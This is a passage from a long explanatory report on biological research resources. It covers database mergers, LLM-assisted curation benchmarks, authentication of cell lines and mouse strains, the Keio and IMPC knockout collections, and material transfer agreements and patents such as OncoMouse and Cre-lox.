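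### Merging the databases

FlyBase, WormBase and Mouse Genome Informatics belong to the Alliance of Genome Resources, which several model organism databases formed in 2016 to build shared infrastructure. The Alliance also covers budding yeast, zebrafish, frogs and rats, and includes the Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains a common vocabulary for what genes do. *Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* describes how each species has a "knowledge center" close to its researchers, while all the centers share central software. In a 2025 letter, the FlyBase team gave 2028 as the target for completing the merger.

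The main reason to merge is that the databases have built separate software to store similar facts. *Perspectives on tracking data reuse across biodata resources* calls this a substantial inefficiency for the databases and for researchers who must learn to use several of them. WormBase also needed to save money, because by 2024 its funding had fallen to less than half of its 2010 level, even before adjusting for inflation. A common format also lets a researcher who finds a gene in worms see more easily what its counterparts do in flies and mice.

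To share software, the databases have to agree on a common format for each type of data, and some details fit that format poorly. For example, the Alliance's standard summary of gene functions uses broad categories that weren't chosen specifically for worms. *WormBase 2024* says that new features could take longer when several communities have to agree on them, but that the larger team of programmers and curators should help.

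WormBase announced that release WS298, planned for late 2025, would be its last. Its curators would continue their work through the Alliance, though some of it might slow during the move. The old website would remain as an archive, and any data types the Alliance had no place for would be available only there. WormBase promised to pay special attention to worm-specific information, such as the record of how each cell descends from the fertilized egg.

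The case for sharing software is strong, since one server or search page can serve several species at little extra cost. Curators are harder to share, because an expert on mouse embryos may not recognize an old fly allele. The Alliance therefore plans to keep curators for each species, but their salaries need funding. In 2026 the US government restored money for the American FlyBase teams but not for curators in Cambridge, so the fly community could end up with better software but fewer people to add new findings.

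Merging also does little to reduce the databases' dependence on one funder. The National Human Genome Research Institute has paid for both FlyBase and the Alliance. The Alliance's grants survived the 2025 cuts to Harvard because they went to other institutions, but a policy change at the institute could affect all the member databases at once.

European funders could spread the risk. On October 6, 2026, the European Commission announced €57 million for three life science resources (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). The largest share, €30 million, is for UniProt, a database of proteins. None of the three is a model organism database, although one annotates the mouse genome as well as the human one. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* reports a further €8 million for other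 life science repositories, which will have to compete for it. The money can pay for maintenance and curation, running costs that the Commission would not cover when Umeå needed help.

### Can software replace curators?

Software now does some of the simpler tasks. In 2004, the worm project *Textpresso* searched papers for a gene symbol followed by an allele in brackets, as in *daf-2(e1370)*. It found 10,286 such pairs, including 1,056 that WormBase did not yet have, and 98 percent of the extracted data needed no manual correction. This worked because worm geneticists write gene and allele names in a standard pattern. Mouse Genome Informatics now uses machine learning to identify relevant papers, which gives its curators more time to read them.

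Working out what a paper found is harder. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI systems can do this by giving them 100 fly genes and a library of 16,898 papers. The systems had to find each gene's functions, its other names and the parts of the body where it is active. The researchers checked the answers against entries by FlyBase's curators. The best system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and could read up to 16 papers per gene. It recovered about 57 percent of the entries on average and cost $5.89 per gene. A version with the smaller GPT-5-mini did almost as well for $0.40 per gene.

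The score of 57 percent is generous in some ways. The researchers gave partial credit for terms close to the right one, and they counted a gene function as found if it was among the system's top 30 suggestions, although the average gene had only about eight functions in the test. A curator would have to reject many wrong suggestions. GPT-5-mini also scored 50 percent on gene functions without reading any papers, compared with 54 percent when it could read them, so some of its success may come from remembering facts that curators had already put online. On the other hand, FlyBase's entries are incomplete, so some of the suggestions counted as wrong could have been right.

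The systems also had trouble with findings that did not fit the existing vocabulary. The researchers hid some terms and let the systems propose new ones. The systems often chose a related term, such as "heart development" for "adult heart development". But of the 44 proposals that the researchers could match to any term in the vocabulary, only six matched a hidden term exactly.

*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's older GPT-4o could identify the mouse strain in descriptions of experiments. It was right for 77 percent of the experiments, and the best models of 2026 did not do significantly better. Many errors came from typing mistakes and inconsistent names in the descriptions, which a better model cannot always resolve. GPT-4o's answers also revealed mistakes by human curators in more than 200 experiments, about 2 percent of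 the total. As an earlier version of the paper acknowledges, the team did not measure how often curators agree with one another, so it is unclear how far the model falls short of a typical curator.

Human curation is also incomplete. WormBase's curators could read fewer than half of the new papers on phenotypes, so without a machine's draft, the rest may get no entry at all. A draft clearly marked as unchecked could still lead users to the right paper. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such systems to help experts decide what to review first, and leaving the final judgment to curators.

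Unchecked entries can do harm if users take them for established facts. *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a 2026 review, describes a study that used AI to predict the functions of 295 supposedly uncharacterized *E. coli* enzymes. Experts found that about 30 percent of the predictions were already in UniProt, and they could refute another 60 percent from published work or basic biology. The AI was predicting functions rather than extracting them from papers, but errors from either method can spread the same way. According to the International Society for Biocuration, mistakes in the Gene Ontology reach dozens of other resources.

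## Misidentified and contaminated strains, and how identity is checked

A correct database entry can still mislead a researcher if the vial in her laboratory doesn't hold the strain named on its label. Biologists call checking for this "authentication". A specimen can fail the check because someone mislabeled it, a second strain got mixed in with it, another strain replaced it entirely, or it changed gradually under its correct label, as the Canton-S flies did.

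| Failure | Typical result of a DNA test | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A clean match to a strain other than the one named | The mistake may be in older copies too |
| Mixture | More versions of a marker than one individual can have | A small amount of the second strain may not show |
| Replacement | A clean match to the invading strain | The result looks the same as for a wrong label |
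| Gradual change | Usually still a match, if the test reads only a few markers | Finding the change takes sequencing, or markers chosen to separate close relatives |

A DNA test can show that a tube holds the wrong strain, but not whether the tube was mislabeled or another strain replaced the right one in the culture. Only records or an older frozen sample can show which happened. If the tube was mislabeled, the right strain may still be in another tube, but if it was replaced, it is gone from that laboratory and perhaps from every other one.

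Biologists have measured misidentification and contamination best in human cell lines, which are cultures of cells that can keep dividing in a dish indefinitely. A cell line starts from a tissue sample, often a tumor. Laboratories name, store and share cell lines much as they do strains.

### How HeLa cells took over other cultures

George Gey and colleagues established the first such human line, HeLa, in 1951 from the cervical cancer of Henrietta Lacks. In the early years, laboratories passed cells to one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*. The laboratories had no standard names for cell lines and no quarantine.

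HeLa cells grow fast, so a tiny contamination can take over a culture. Suppose one HeLa cell gets in among a million others, and HeLa cells double every day while the others double every two days. The ratio of HeLa cells to the rest then doubles every two days. Laboratories must regularly move some of the cells to a fresh dish, but this doesn't change the ratio, because it removes both kinds in the same proportion. After 20 days about one cell in a thousand is HeLa, which a routine DNA profile would probably miss. A million is about 2 to the power of 20, so HeLa cells make up half of the culture after 40 days and outnumber the original cells by a million to one after 80.

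In the late 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 or 19 (accounts differ) supposedly independent cell lines were HeLa. Walter Nelson-Rees later raised the number to more than 40. He checked for two features of HeLa cells, a form of one enzyme that is rare outside people of African descent and the lack of a Y chromosome, which is suspicious in a line that supposedly came from a man. Many colleagues disbelieved and resented both researchers.

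### Comparing DNA profiles

Millions of people share each of those clues. The standard test today, short tandem repeat (STR) profiling, is far more specific. It counts the repeats at markers, places in the genome where a short piece of DNA repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats varies between people, and everyone has two copies of most markers, one from each parent. A profile might show 9 and 12 repeats at the first marker and 15 and 17 at the second. If unrelated people matched at each marker one time in ten, and the markers were independent, eight markers would all match by chance about one time in 100 million.

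A "liver cancer" line with HeLa's numbers at every marker is almost certainly HeLa. One person can have at most two numbers at each marker, so three or four numbers at several markers suggest a mixture. Cancer cells complicate this, since they can lose one copy of a marker or gain extra versions of it. The published standard for the test, issued in 2012 and revised in 2021, includes advice on interpreting such profiles (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022, *Cell line authentication*).

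An STR profile identifies the person the cells came from, but not the tissue. Biologists first took the liver line Hep-G2 for one kind of liver cancer and have since confirmed that it is another. Comparing STR profiles could not have revealed the error.

Cell lines from other species need a different test. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* describes six widely used lines of adenoid cystic carcinoma, a cancer that usually starts in the salivary glands. STR profiles showed that three of them were HeLa and a fourth was a bladder cancer line. The team identified the other two as mouse and rat by DNA barcoding, which reads a stretch of DNA that differs between species. The laboratory had never grown HeLa cells alongside these lines and had kept none of the other contaminants in its incubators, so the lines had probably been replaced before they arrived.

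A volunteer group, the International Cell Line Authentication Committee, keeps a register of lines that have failed such tests. Its members review the published evidence before adding a line to one of two tables. In June 2021 the first table had 531 lines with no known authentic stock, which researchers can only relabel or stop using. The second had 45 lines for which some stocks are wrong but authentic ones survive, so researchers can order replacements.

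### Counting the affected papers

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many papers used misidentified cell lines. They started with the 451 lines that the register then listed as having no authentic stock. For 255 of these, they found the paper that first described the line and assumed that every later paper citing it had probably used the line. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines. Some names, such as WISH, have other meanings, so they read samples of 100 papers and tightened the search until no systematic errors remained.

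Together, the searches found 32,755 papers, a little under 1 percent of all papers on cells. Other papers had cited these more than 500,000 times. The problem was also current, as 57 percent of the papers had appeared since 2000.

The count of 32,755 papers does not measure how many conclusions are wrong. Some experiments need only a human cell of some kind, and a paper that cites a flawed result may not depend on it. About 6.5 percent of the sampled papers did not belong in the count, including some that had given the cells' true identity. But the search also missed papers that name their cells only in the methods section, where Souren and colleagues say cells are usually named. They think the count is "only the tip of the iceberg".

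Horbach and Halffman also followed individual lines, and these cases are better evidence of harm than the total. ALVA-31 was supposed to be a new prostate cancer line, but in 2001 biologists found that it was identical to an older one, PC-3. Of 22 later papers that referred to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the problem. The mistake mattered even though both lines are prostate cancer, because one team repeated its experiment in PC-3 cells to rule out an effect specific to ALVA-31, and so compared the line with itself.

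### Warnings, rules and compliance

The ALVA-31 papers suggest that publishing a register does not make researchers read it. A Research Resource Identifier (RRID), the code that authors cite for their materials, could help because an author who looks up the code for a listed line sees a warning. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, tested whether papers with RRIDs use fewer problematic lines. Their software searched the methods sections of about two million papers and found 305,161 mentions of cell lines, counting each line once per paper. About 8.7 percent matched a list of problematic lines. In 634 papers with RRIDs, 50 of 1,502 lines (3.3 percent) matched the list.

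Part of the gap depends on how the software matched names. When the team counted only exact matches, the general rate fell to 5.1 percent, still significantly higher than 3.3 percent. The papers with identifiers do not seem to have done better because they appeared in better journals. In the journals that published them, an average of 17.1 percent of papers on cell lines used a problematic line, against 16.1 percent overall.

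The study could not rule out that researchers who look up an identifier are already more careful about their cells and would have avoided the problematic lines without a warning. Some could also have seen the warning, kept the cells and left out the identifier. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the warning changed anyone's choice of cells. Not all 50 lines were a cause for concern, either. Some authors had bought authentic cells of a line that was contaminated only in certain laboratories, and the team thought that about ten of the 50 needed a closer look.

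Funders and journals can also require proof of identity. In 2015, NIH adopted stricter guidelines for authenticating key biological materials, including cell lines. *Nature*, Cell Press, the American Association for Cancer Research and EMBO Press also have authentication policies. Souren and colleagues consider these looser than the policy of the *International Journal of Cancer*, for which several of them work.

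Since 2010, the *International Journal of Cancer* has asked authors to document the identity of every human cell line before peer review. The documents must now be no more than three years old, and a trained staff member checks them. Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 manuscripts that used 4,138 human cell lines. About 65 percent arrived without valid documents, so most authors either had not tested their cells recently or had not read the rules. The journal draws papers from many countries, so this figure doesn't directly measure compliance with NIH's guidelines.

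The checks found 216 misidentified lines, or 5.2 percent. Another line had completely replaced 186 of them, 16 were mixtures, and 14 were accidental hybrids, in which cells of two lines had fused. HeLa was the contaminant in 44 percent of cases. The true rate could be higher, because authors never supplied valid documents for a quarter of the lines. The journal rejected 35 manuscripts over severe problems with cell lines, including six with falsified documents. Most of the rejected papers later appeared in other journals, so strict checks at one journal may not keep bad cell lines out of the literature.

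Contamination rates also depend on where a laboratory gets its cells. A German cell bank tested 848 leukemia and lymphoma lines it received between 1990 and 2014. Contamination fell from 15 to 6 percent over the period among lines that came from their originator or a certified bank, but stayed between 14 and 18 percent among lines passed on by other laboratories. This is some of the clearest evidence for getting material from a stock center instead of another laboratory that uses it.

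### What a DNA panel found in mice

Strains of organisms also get mislabeled or accidentally crossbred. Twelve supposedly wild worm strains turned out to be N2 or its descendants, and customers of the fly species center complained of receiving the wrong flies. The Jackson Laboratory, which sells genetic testing, warns that researchers usually check the genetic background of a colleague's mice only after something goes wrong, such as pups with an unexpected coat color.

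*Content and Performance of the MiniMUGA Genotyping Array* (Sigmon, Blanchard and colleagues, 2020) introduced a DNA chip for checking the genetic identity of mice. MiniMUGA reads 10,819 positions where a single letter of DNA varies between mice. Of these, 3,254 are diagnostic, meaning they identify one substrain or a few related ones, so the chip can distinguish C57BL/6J from C57BL/6N. It also detects pieces of DNA that researchers commonly add to mice.

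The MiniMUGA chip can find errors that no label would reveal. ORIP, the NIH office that funds the main US mouse repositories, describes a strain that was almost uniform, as its congenic name implied. But the chip showed that nobody had crossed the strain to a male of the recipient strain. Males inherit their Y chromosome only from their fathers, so the strain's Y chromosome did not come from the recipient strain.

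In May 2026, a team led by Fernando Pardo-Manuel de Villena of the University of North Carolina published a much larger survey in *Science*. It tested 611 samples from 341 strains held by the Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Centers, a network of US repositories. The engineered mutation was generally present, but Beckwith reports in *Improved genetic quality control required to ensure mouse models' rigor* that about half of the samples did not fully match their strain's official name. Most mismatches involved the wrong substrain, the wrong type of strain or an undeclared piece of added DNA. Only about 20 percent of the strains met every expectation set by their names.

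Many of these discrepancies were minor, and some strains were more uniform than their names implied. Undeclared DNA is more worrying. UNC Health's *UNC launches new tool to ensure accuracy, rigor of mouse-based biomedical research* (2026) mentions hidden copies of the gene for Cre, an enzyme that cuts DNA at marked sites. Geneticists use Cre to delete a marked gene in one tissue, such as the liver. If the mice also carry an undeclared Cre gene that is active in the brain, Cre deletes the marked gene there too, and the researcher may wrongly attribute a change in behavior to the gene's loss in the liver.

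The survey covered one country's repositories and did not show that the discrepancies had caused experimental errors, as two immunologists point out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Many of the mouse models used in laboratories show inconsistencies*. Colonies in ordinary laboratories could have more or fewer discrepancies. The researchers helped develop the test they recommend, but another expert quoted there, who runs a mouse repository, agrees with them about the problem and notes that whole-genome sequencing would also work.

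The result is still awkward for the repositories, because *The Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Center (MMRRC)*, an earlier account of the same network, had listed "full genetic annotation and documentation" of each mouse among its quality checks. But much of what a repository knows about a strain's breeding comes from the donor, and Pardo-Manuel de Villena and colleagues blame the former lack of cheap, widely usable tests rather than careless research. The North Carolina repository now reports the genetic makeup of each strain it tests.

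Europe's public mouse repository had not made such testing routine by June 2026. INFRAFRONTIER's *Response to Growing Discussion on Genetic Quality Control* (2026) calls quality control a responsibility shared by donors, repositories, users, funders and journals, and says INFRAFRONTIER's members are working out how to test genetic backgrounds in some of their work. Sharing responsibility is reasonable because none of these groups sees every step, but it also lets each assume that another has done the test.

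### Who holds the reference

A DNA profile can identify a specimen only if there is a profile of known identity to compare it with. Cellosaurus, a database at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, has the largest collection of STR profiles for human cells. In 2022 it had profiles for more than 8,000 of the roughly 102,000 human lines it listed. For the other nine in ten, a researcher can check that her cells do not match any line with a known profile, but she cannot confirm that they are the line she ordered. The *International Journal of Cancer* accepts this weaker check when no reference profile exists.

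A reference is also unreliable if the specimen it came from was misidentified. When a Chinese cell bank tested 69 samples of cell lines first established in China, 59 were misidentified, nearly all of them HeLa or apparent hybrids with HeLa. If the contamination happened while the founders were establishing a line, even their earliest frozen tube contains the wrong cells. Only tissue or DNA from the original patient could then serve as a reference, and laboratories have not always kept any.

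For mice, the University of North Carolina group that runs MiniMUGA also maintains its references. *The updated mouse universal genotyping array bioinformatic pipeline improves genetic QC* (Blanchard, Sigmon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the references were built from 1,642 samples of 242 inbred strains. The group needed several mice per strain because geneticists had found the diagnostic DNA letters by sequencing a single mouse from each substrain. If a letter had been unique to that mouse, every other mouse of its substrain would have appeared misidentified.

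## Collections that cover every gene

Researchers made most of the strains in a stock center for their own projects, and curators took them because they thought others would want them. Popular genes therefore have many mutants, and obscure genes have few or none. A user who cannot find a mutant for a gene also cannot tell whether nobody tried to make one, the mutants all died, or someone made one but never sent it in. Some geneticists have instead started from a list of every known gene in a species and tried to disable each one.

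When a collection is made from a list of genes, its makers can count and explain the gaps. They use one method and one genetic background, so two mutants should differ only in which gene they lack. If they also test every mutant in the same way, they will find many genes whose loss has no visible effect. A laboratory that chose a gene because it expected an effect has much less reason to publish a finding of no effect.

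### The Keio collection

The Keio collection, named after Keio University in Japan, is a set of *E. coli* strains that each lack one gene. Baba, Ara and colleagues (2006), in *Construction of Escherichia coli K-12 in-frame, single-gene knockout mutants*, explain how they made it. Earlier groups had disrupted genes by inserting mobile pieces of DNA, but then had to find where each piece had landed. A gene with an insertion may also still partly work.

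The Keio team removed almost all of each gene. They copied a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin and added 50 letters to each end of the copy to match the DNA on either side of the target. They put this DNA into cells of the K-12 strain BW25113 containing enzymes from the virus lambda, which swap matching stretches of DNA. In a few cells the resistance gene replaced the target, and those cells could grow on a plate containing kanamycin. The team then tested several colonies to confirm that the new DNA was in the right position.

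Because many *E. coli* genes overlap, deleting one can damage its neighbor. The gene *dedD* at first seemed essential because the planned deletion also changed the end of *folC*, an essential gene that overlaps *dedD* by 11 letters. When the team moved the edge of the deletion, the cells survived without *dedD*.

The team targeted 4,288 genes and obtained mutants for 3,985, or 93 percent. The other 303 are candidates for essential genes, at least at the temperature and on the rich medium the team used. Other gaps have simpler explanations, such as the seven genes that were already disrupted in BW25113.

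This coverage makes negative results more informative. *Escherichia coli genes affecting recipient ability in plasmid conjugation* looked for genes that a bacterium needs to receive a plasmid from another cell. It tested the transfer of one plasmid into 3,908 Keio mutants, and no deletion prevented it. The same result from a few hundred miscellaneous mutants would have meant little. But the collection could not show whether receiving the plasmid requires an essential gene, or whether two genes can each make up for the loss of the other.

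Researchers can also use the collection to study a typical gene. *Variation in the Fitness Effects of Mutations with Population Density and Size* used 100 strains drawn at random from the 3,816 Keio strains at the Yale stock center. A random draw from the center's other strains would have favored genes that geneticists had already found interesting. One institution can hold both kinds of collection. According to Grantome, the Yale center had about 8,500 strains in active use after taking in the Keio set, which made up nearly half of them.

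### Errors that a second copy did not catch

The Keio team kept two independently made mutants for each deletion, or 7,970 strains in all. A strain may grow slowly because of the missing gene or because of an unnoticed mutation elsewhere, but if both strains grow slowly, the missing gene is the more likely cause. The second strain is also a spare in case the first becomes contaminated.

In *Update on the Keio collection of Escherichia coli single-gene deletion mutants* (2009), Yamamoto, Nakahigashi and colleagues rechecked 7,728 of the strains, two for each of 3,864 genes. They tested each strain for DNA from inside the gene it was supposed to lack. For 3,800 genes, at least one of the two strains was correct. For 33 genes, the samples were mixtures, and the team could recover the right mutant by growing single colonies. The test did not work for six genes. For the remaining 25, both strains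 had the deletion but also an intact second copy of the gene.

The selection method explains why these duplications could affect both strains. Baba and colleagues estimated that about 0.2 percent of cells carry duplicated genes. When a gene is essential, a cell that loses its only copy dies, so the cells that survive on the kanamycin plate are those that had a second copy. Making a second mutant selects for the same kind of cell. Another database already listed 14 of the 25 genes as essential. A second strain protects against accidents that affect only one strain, but much less against a weakness in the procedure used to make both.

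By 2009, distributors had sent out more than four million samples from the collection. A researcher who tested one of the 25 faulty mutants could have concluded that *E. coli* grows well without a gene that the cells still had. Japan's National Institute of Genetics warns users about these mutants on its catalogue page, *Keio コレクション*.

The recheck tested only for the targeted genes, so it could not detect mutations elsewhere. *Potential confounding mutations in Keio knockout strains* raises this concern about strains that laboratories have been regrowing for more than 17 years. The original gene list is also outdated. By December 2008, the reference record for MG1655 included 97 genes that the project had not targeted.

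### The mouse pipeline

Doing the same for mice was too much work for one laboratory. In 2004, American geneticists proposed the Knockout Mouse Project, and European geneticists proposed a similar program. An international effort then produced mouse stem cells with altered versions of nearly every gene. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC), founded in 2011, makes mice with disabled genes and tests them. In *The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium*, Lloyd (2024) describes it as a group of 21 institutions in 15 countries. Lloyd, who receives NIH funding for consortium work, says that earlier studies had concentrated on popular genes and usually tested only male mice.

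The consortium uses standardized phenotyping, in which every center tests its mouse lines by the same written procedures. To disable a gene, the centers originally used the altered stem cells, but more recently they have used CRISPR to delete an essential part of the gene in mouse embryos. The mice have a C57BL/6N background, and the centers aim to test seven males and seven females of each line. They measure many traits, including how the mice move in an open arena, how well they hear and how fast they clear sugar from the blood. They also record the heart's rhythm and X-ray the skeleton.

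Each center also tests unaltered mice over the same period, because a new batch of food or a recalibrated machine could otherwise look like the effect of a gene. The consortium puts the data online without waiting to publish its own papers. Public repositories in the United States, Europe and Asia supply the mice.

Because the lines at a center share these controls, each comparison can be more precise. With 14 mutants and 14 controls, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.38 standard deviations of the trait. With 500 controls it is about 0.27, and adding more hardly helps because there are still only 14 mutants. Even then, a mutation has to shift a trait by about three quarters of a standard deviation for a simple test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The consortium runs so many tests that it needs stricter thresholds, so a result of "no effect"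 rules out only fairly large effects.

IMPC (2026) lists 10,557 mutant lines from 12 centers in Data Release 25.0, with data on 258,630 mutant mice and 85,815 controls. The previous release covered 9,605 genes and reported 111,664 significant effects, according to the consortium's announcement, *IMPC Data Release 24 Now Available*. The number of effects also depends on the counting rules. In Release 25.0, an abnormality found by examining the organs counts only if the center examined at least four mutants and the abnormality was at least 25 percentage points more common in them than in controls. The consortium warns that the new count is not directly comparable with the old one.

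### Which genes a mouse needs to survive

Dickinson, Flenniken and colleagues (2016), in *High-throughput discovery of novel developmental phenotypes*, used the first 1,751 lines to find genes that mice cannot live without. They mated mice that each had one working and one disabled copy of a gene, so a quarter of the pups should inherit two disabled copies. If a line produced at least 28 pups and none had two disabled copies, the team classed the loss of the gene as lethal. When such pups survive normally, the chance of seeing none among 28 is 0.75^28, or about one in 3,000, so the team could expect fewer than one false alarm among all 1,751 lines.

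Losing the gene was lethal in 410 lines (23 percent). In another 198 (11 percent), fewer than half the expected number of pups survived. The lethal share ranged from 4.8 percent at one center to 52.7 percent at another, which the team attributes mainly to differences in how the centers chose their genes. The overall figure therefore depends partly on which genes the centers studied first. The team had complete data on the time of death for 242 of the lethal lines. In 147 of these, the embryos died within the first 12.5 days of development.

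Mice with the same mutation and genetic background differed more than the team expected. Among those without the gene *Acvr2a*, some embryos had a small or missing lower jaw, some had a single eye, and some mice survived. Genes whose loss killed only some mice were more likely to have a close relative elsewhere in the genome than genes whose loss killed all of them. The team suggests that the related gene can sometimes compensate for the missing one, depending on chance differences in gene activity. A shared genetic background cannot remove this variation, so researchers still need to examine several animals per line.

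### Effects that differ between males and females

The consortium tests both sexes, so it can check whether a mutation affects them differently. *Prevalence of sexual dimorphism in mammalian phenotypic traits* (Karp, Mason and colleagues, 2017) analyzed up to 234 traits in 14,250 control mice and 40,192 mutants from 2,186 lines. It tested whether a mutation affected a trait and, if it did, whether the effect depended on sex.

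For traits measured on a continuous scale, the mutation had a significant effect in 7,929 of 110,586 data sets, or 7.2 percent. Of those effects, 1,407 (17.7 percent) depended on sex. With a stricter threshold for false positives, that share fell to 12.0 percent. For traits sorted into categories, such as the shape of the whiskers, 13.3 percent of effects depended on sex, but this figure is less certain because the team accepted a false discovery rate of 20 percent.

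Most of the sex-dependent effects on continuous traits were significant in only one sex, so a laboratory that tested only males would have missed those that appeared only in females. The true share could be higher than these figures, because a test with about seven mice of each sex will miss many small differences.

### Do other centers get the same results?

Few mouse genes have had a repeat test of this kind. Release 24 had 10,341 lines for 9,605 genes, so at most 736 genes (fewer than 8 percent) could have had a second line. So most of the evidence that results reproduce across centers is indirect.

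Where Karp and colleagues could compare control mice from different centers, the difference between males and females went in opposite directions for only 8.7 percent of traits. This is encouraging, because the centers differed in diet, housing and the mice's gut bacteria. But sex differences appeared in 56.6 percent of the continuous data sets, so they are much easier to detect than the effect of a typical mutation.

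A European forerunner of the consortium altered 320 genes in mice and tested the animals at several centers. One of its scientists, David Adams, said that the shared standards produced "robust, reproducible data", according to The Scientist's *Mouse Study Catalogs Gene Functions*. However, in the four-center comparison of C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N, the centers agreed on many differences but not on which substrain was more active, so shared procedures seem to help more with some traits than with others.

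### What one background and fixed tests leave out

A mutation that has no effect in C57BL/6N mice may have one in another strain, just as the mutations that make mice diabetic do more harm in some backgrounds than in others. The consortium argued for using one background because researchers had often described theirs badly, which made mutants hard to compare. That is a good reason to standardize, but a negative result still can't be assumed to hold in other strains. Researchers can order a line and cross it into a second background, though doing so by backcrossing takes years. The common background is not perfectly uniform either, because the centers used supporting mice from three C57BL/6N colonies.

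A fixed series of tests can also miss effects it was not designed to find. Dickinson and colleagues report that three-dimensional imaging of embryos revealed defects that an examination by eye might have missed. Earlier studies had shown that mice without the gene *Cbx4* have a small thymus. Automated measurements of the images confirmed this and showed that the adrenal glands were also too small. The consortium makes its images public, so other researchers can look for defects that its own staff did not look for. To study a trait that nobody recorded, such as the response to a particular infection, they would have to order the mice and run their own test.

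### Unused lines and unfinished genes

A program that covers every gene will produce some mice that nobody wants. Lloyd reports that researchers have ordered more than 6,000 of the consortium's lines. The consortium had produced 9,594 by then, so more than a third may never have had an order. Repositories can freeze these lines as sperm or embryos, which are cheap to keep, as frozen worms are, but this doesn't recover the money spent on making and testing the mice.

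The consortium replies that its data are useful even to people who never order a mouse. A doctor whose patient has a mutation in a little-known gene can look up what happened to mice that lacked that gene. A 2025 preprint, *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium*, counts more than 1,400 mouse models that reproduce features of human disease and more than 8,000 papers that rely on the consortium's data or materials. These totals do not show how evenly that use is spread across genes.

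The current round of funding ends by 2027. Lloyd expected the consortium to have tested 11,846 lines by then, covering about 60 percent of the mouse genes with human counterparts and leaving 7,328 to study. That now looks optimistic because Release 25.0 has only about 200 more lines than Release 24, although published data may lag behind the testing.

Progress also depends on a few centers. Since IMPC's *Data release 20.1*, the total has grown by 1,163 lines, of which 745 came from three American centers. The two British centers had contributed almost 2,500 lines before that release and have added three lines since.

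Lloyd wrote in 2024 that nobody had set out a plan for the remaining genes. For a 2025 conference, IMPC's *Insights from the Past, Shaping the Future* invited opinions on whether the program should continue. Lloyd compares stopping now to ending the Human Genome Project after 14 of the 23 chromosome pairs. The comparison is fair for a researcher who wants to find every gene that affects hearing, because she needs every gene tested. Stopping would matter much less to someone studying a gene that the consortium has already tested.

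## Patents, transfer agreements and the effect of open access

A collection that covers every gene helps only the researchers who can get the strains. A patent lets its owner legally stop others from making or using an invention for a limited time. But someone who holds the only living copies of a strain can keep it from others without a patent, by refusing to send it.

Patents do not always determine which research materials scientists can get. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) reports that the University of Utah received a patent on the method for making knockout mice in 1987 but never enforced it against researchers. The Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice for roughly what it cost to produce them. Conversely, scientists cannot get an unpatented mutant if the only lab that has it is a rival that will not share it. *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research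 Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) explains why such a refusal can be a bigger obstacle than a patent. A scientist can carry on without a license, often without knowing that she needs one, but she may have to stop if the only person with the material refuses to share it.

### What a transfer agreement restricts

A material transfer agreement (MTA) is a contract under which one institution sends research material to another. It typically restricts the material to research use, forbids the recipient to pass it on, and leaves ownership with the provider. Some providers also want to review the recipient's papers before publication or to receive royalties. Others ask for reach-through rights, which are claims on discoveries or products the recipient later develops with the material.

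Walsh and colleagues surveyed American biomedical researchers in late 2004. Academics reported that companies supplying them had first proposed much more demanding terms than other academics had.

| Term first proposed | Agreements from academics | Agreements from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on publication | 18 percent | 58 percent |
| Reach-through rights | 29 percent | 63 percent |
| Royalties | 12 percent | 32 percent |
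| Co-authorship | 12 percent | 15 percent |

In 1995 NIH published the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement to spare institutions from negotiating the terms of each transfer. An institution accepts the standard terms once, and its scientists need only a short letter for each transfer to or from another institution that has signed. If every pair among 100 institutions negotiated separately, they would need 4,950 negotiations, but a common agreement needs only 100 signatures.

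The saving depends on both sides accepting the standard terms, and a company that hopes to sell the material has reason to ask for more. Nine years later, 40 percent of the agreements in the survey still required negotiation, and 26 percent took more than a month to negotiate. Only 42 percent of requests involved an agreement, so these long negotiations affected about 11 percent of all requests.

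Even an agreement that nobody negotiates can cause delay. To order from the Keio collection of *E. coli* mutants, the head of a research group has to print the agreement, sign it and post two originals to Mishima in Japan, according to the National Institute of Genetics' *MTA Keio Sample*. The institute does not accept the form by email. Researchers can announce an order by fax, but the institute prepares the bacteria only after the signed originals arrive. Anyone who wants the strains for anything other than non-commercial research has to contact a different institute, in Nara.

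### OncoMouse and Cre-lox

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important methods of engineering mice. It had helped fund Philip Leder's laboratory at Harvard, which inserted cancer-causing genes into mice to make them prone to tumors. Harvard received a patent on this method and the resulting "OncoMouse" in 1988 and licensed it exclusively to DuPont. Brian Sauer, a researcher at DuPont, developed the other method, Cre-lox, which uses the Cre enzyme to switch genes on or off in a chosen tissue. DuPont received a patent on it in 1990.

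The patents also covered mice that other laboratories made with these methods, so a geneticist needed DuPont's permission to give away a mouse she had made herself. An earlier draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), lists the conditions. The giver and the recipient both had to sign DuPont's license, pay a fee and use a formal transfer agreement. They also had to report to DuPont every year on their experiments and grant it reach-through rights on any commercial product. Early fly geneticists had also disclosed their plans when they asked a colleague for flies, but the colleague claimed no share of the results.

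Mouse geneticists objected that DuPont was using its patents to restrict exchanges that academics had long taken for granted. One called the company's practices "a whole new way of doing science". Some scientists shared the mice against their universities' advice, and others tried unsuccessfully to have the patents invalidated. In 1992 Ken Paigen, the director of the Jackson Laboratory, announced that the laboratory would distribute OncoMice without a license. Many researchers still hesitated to use them, because DuPont could have sued.

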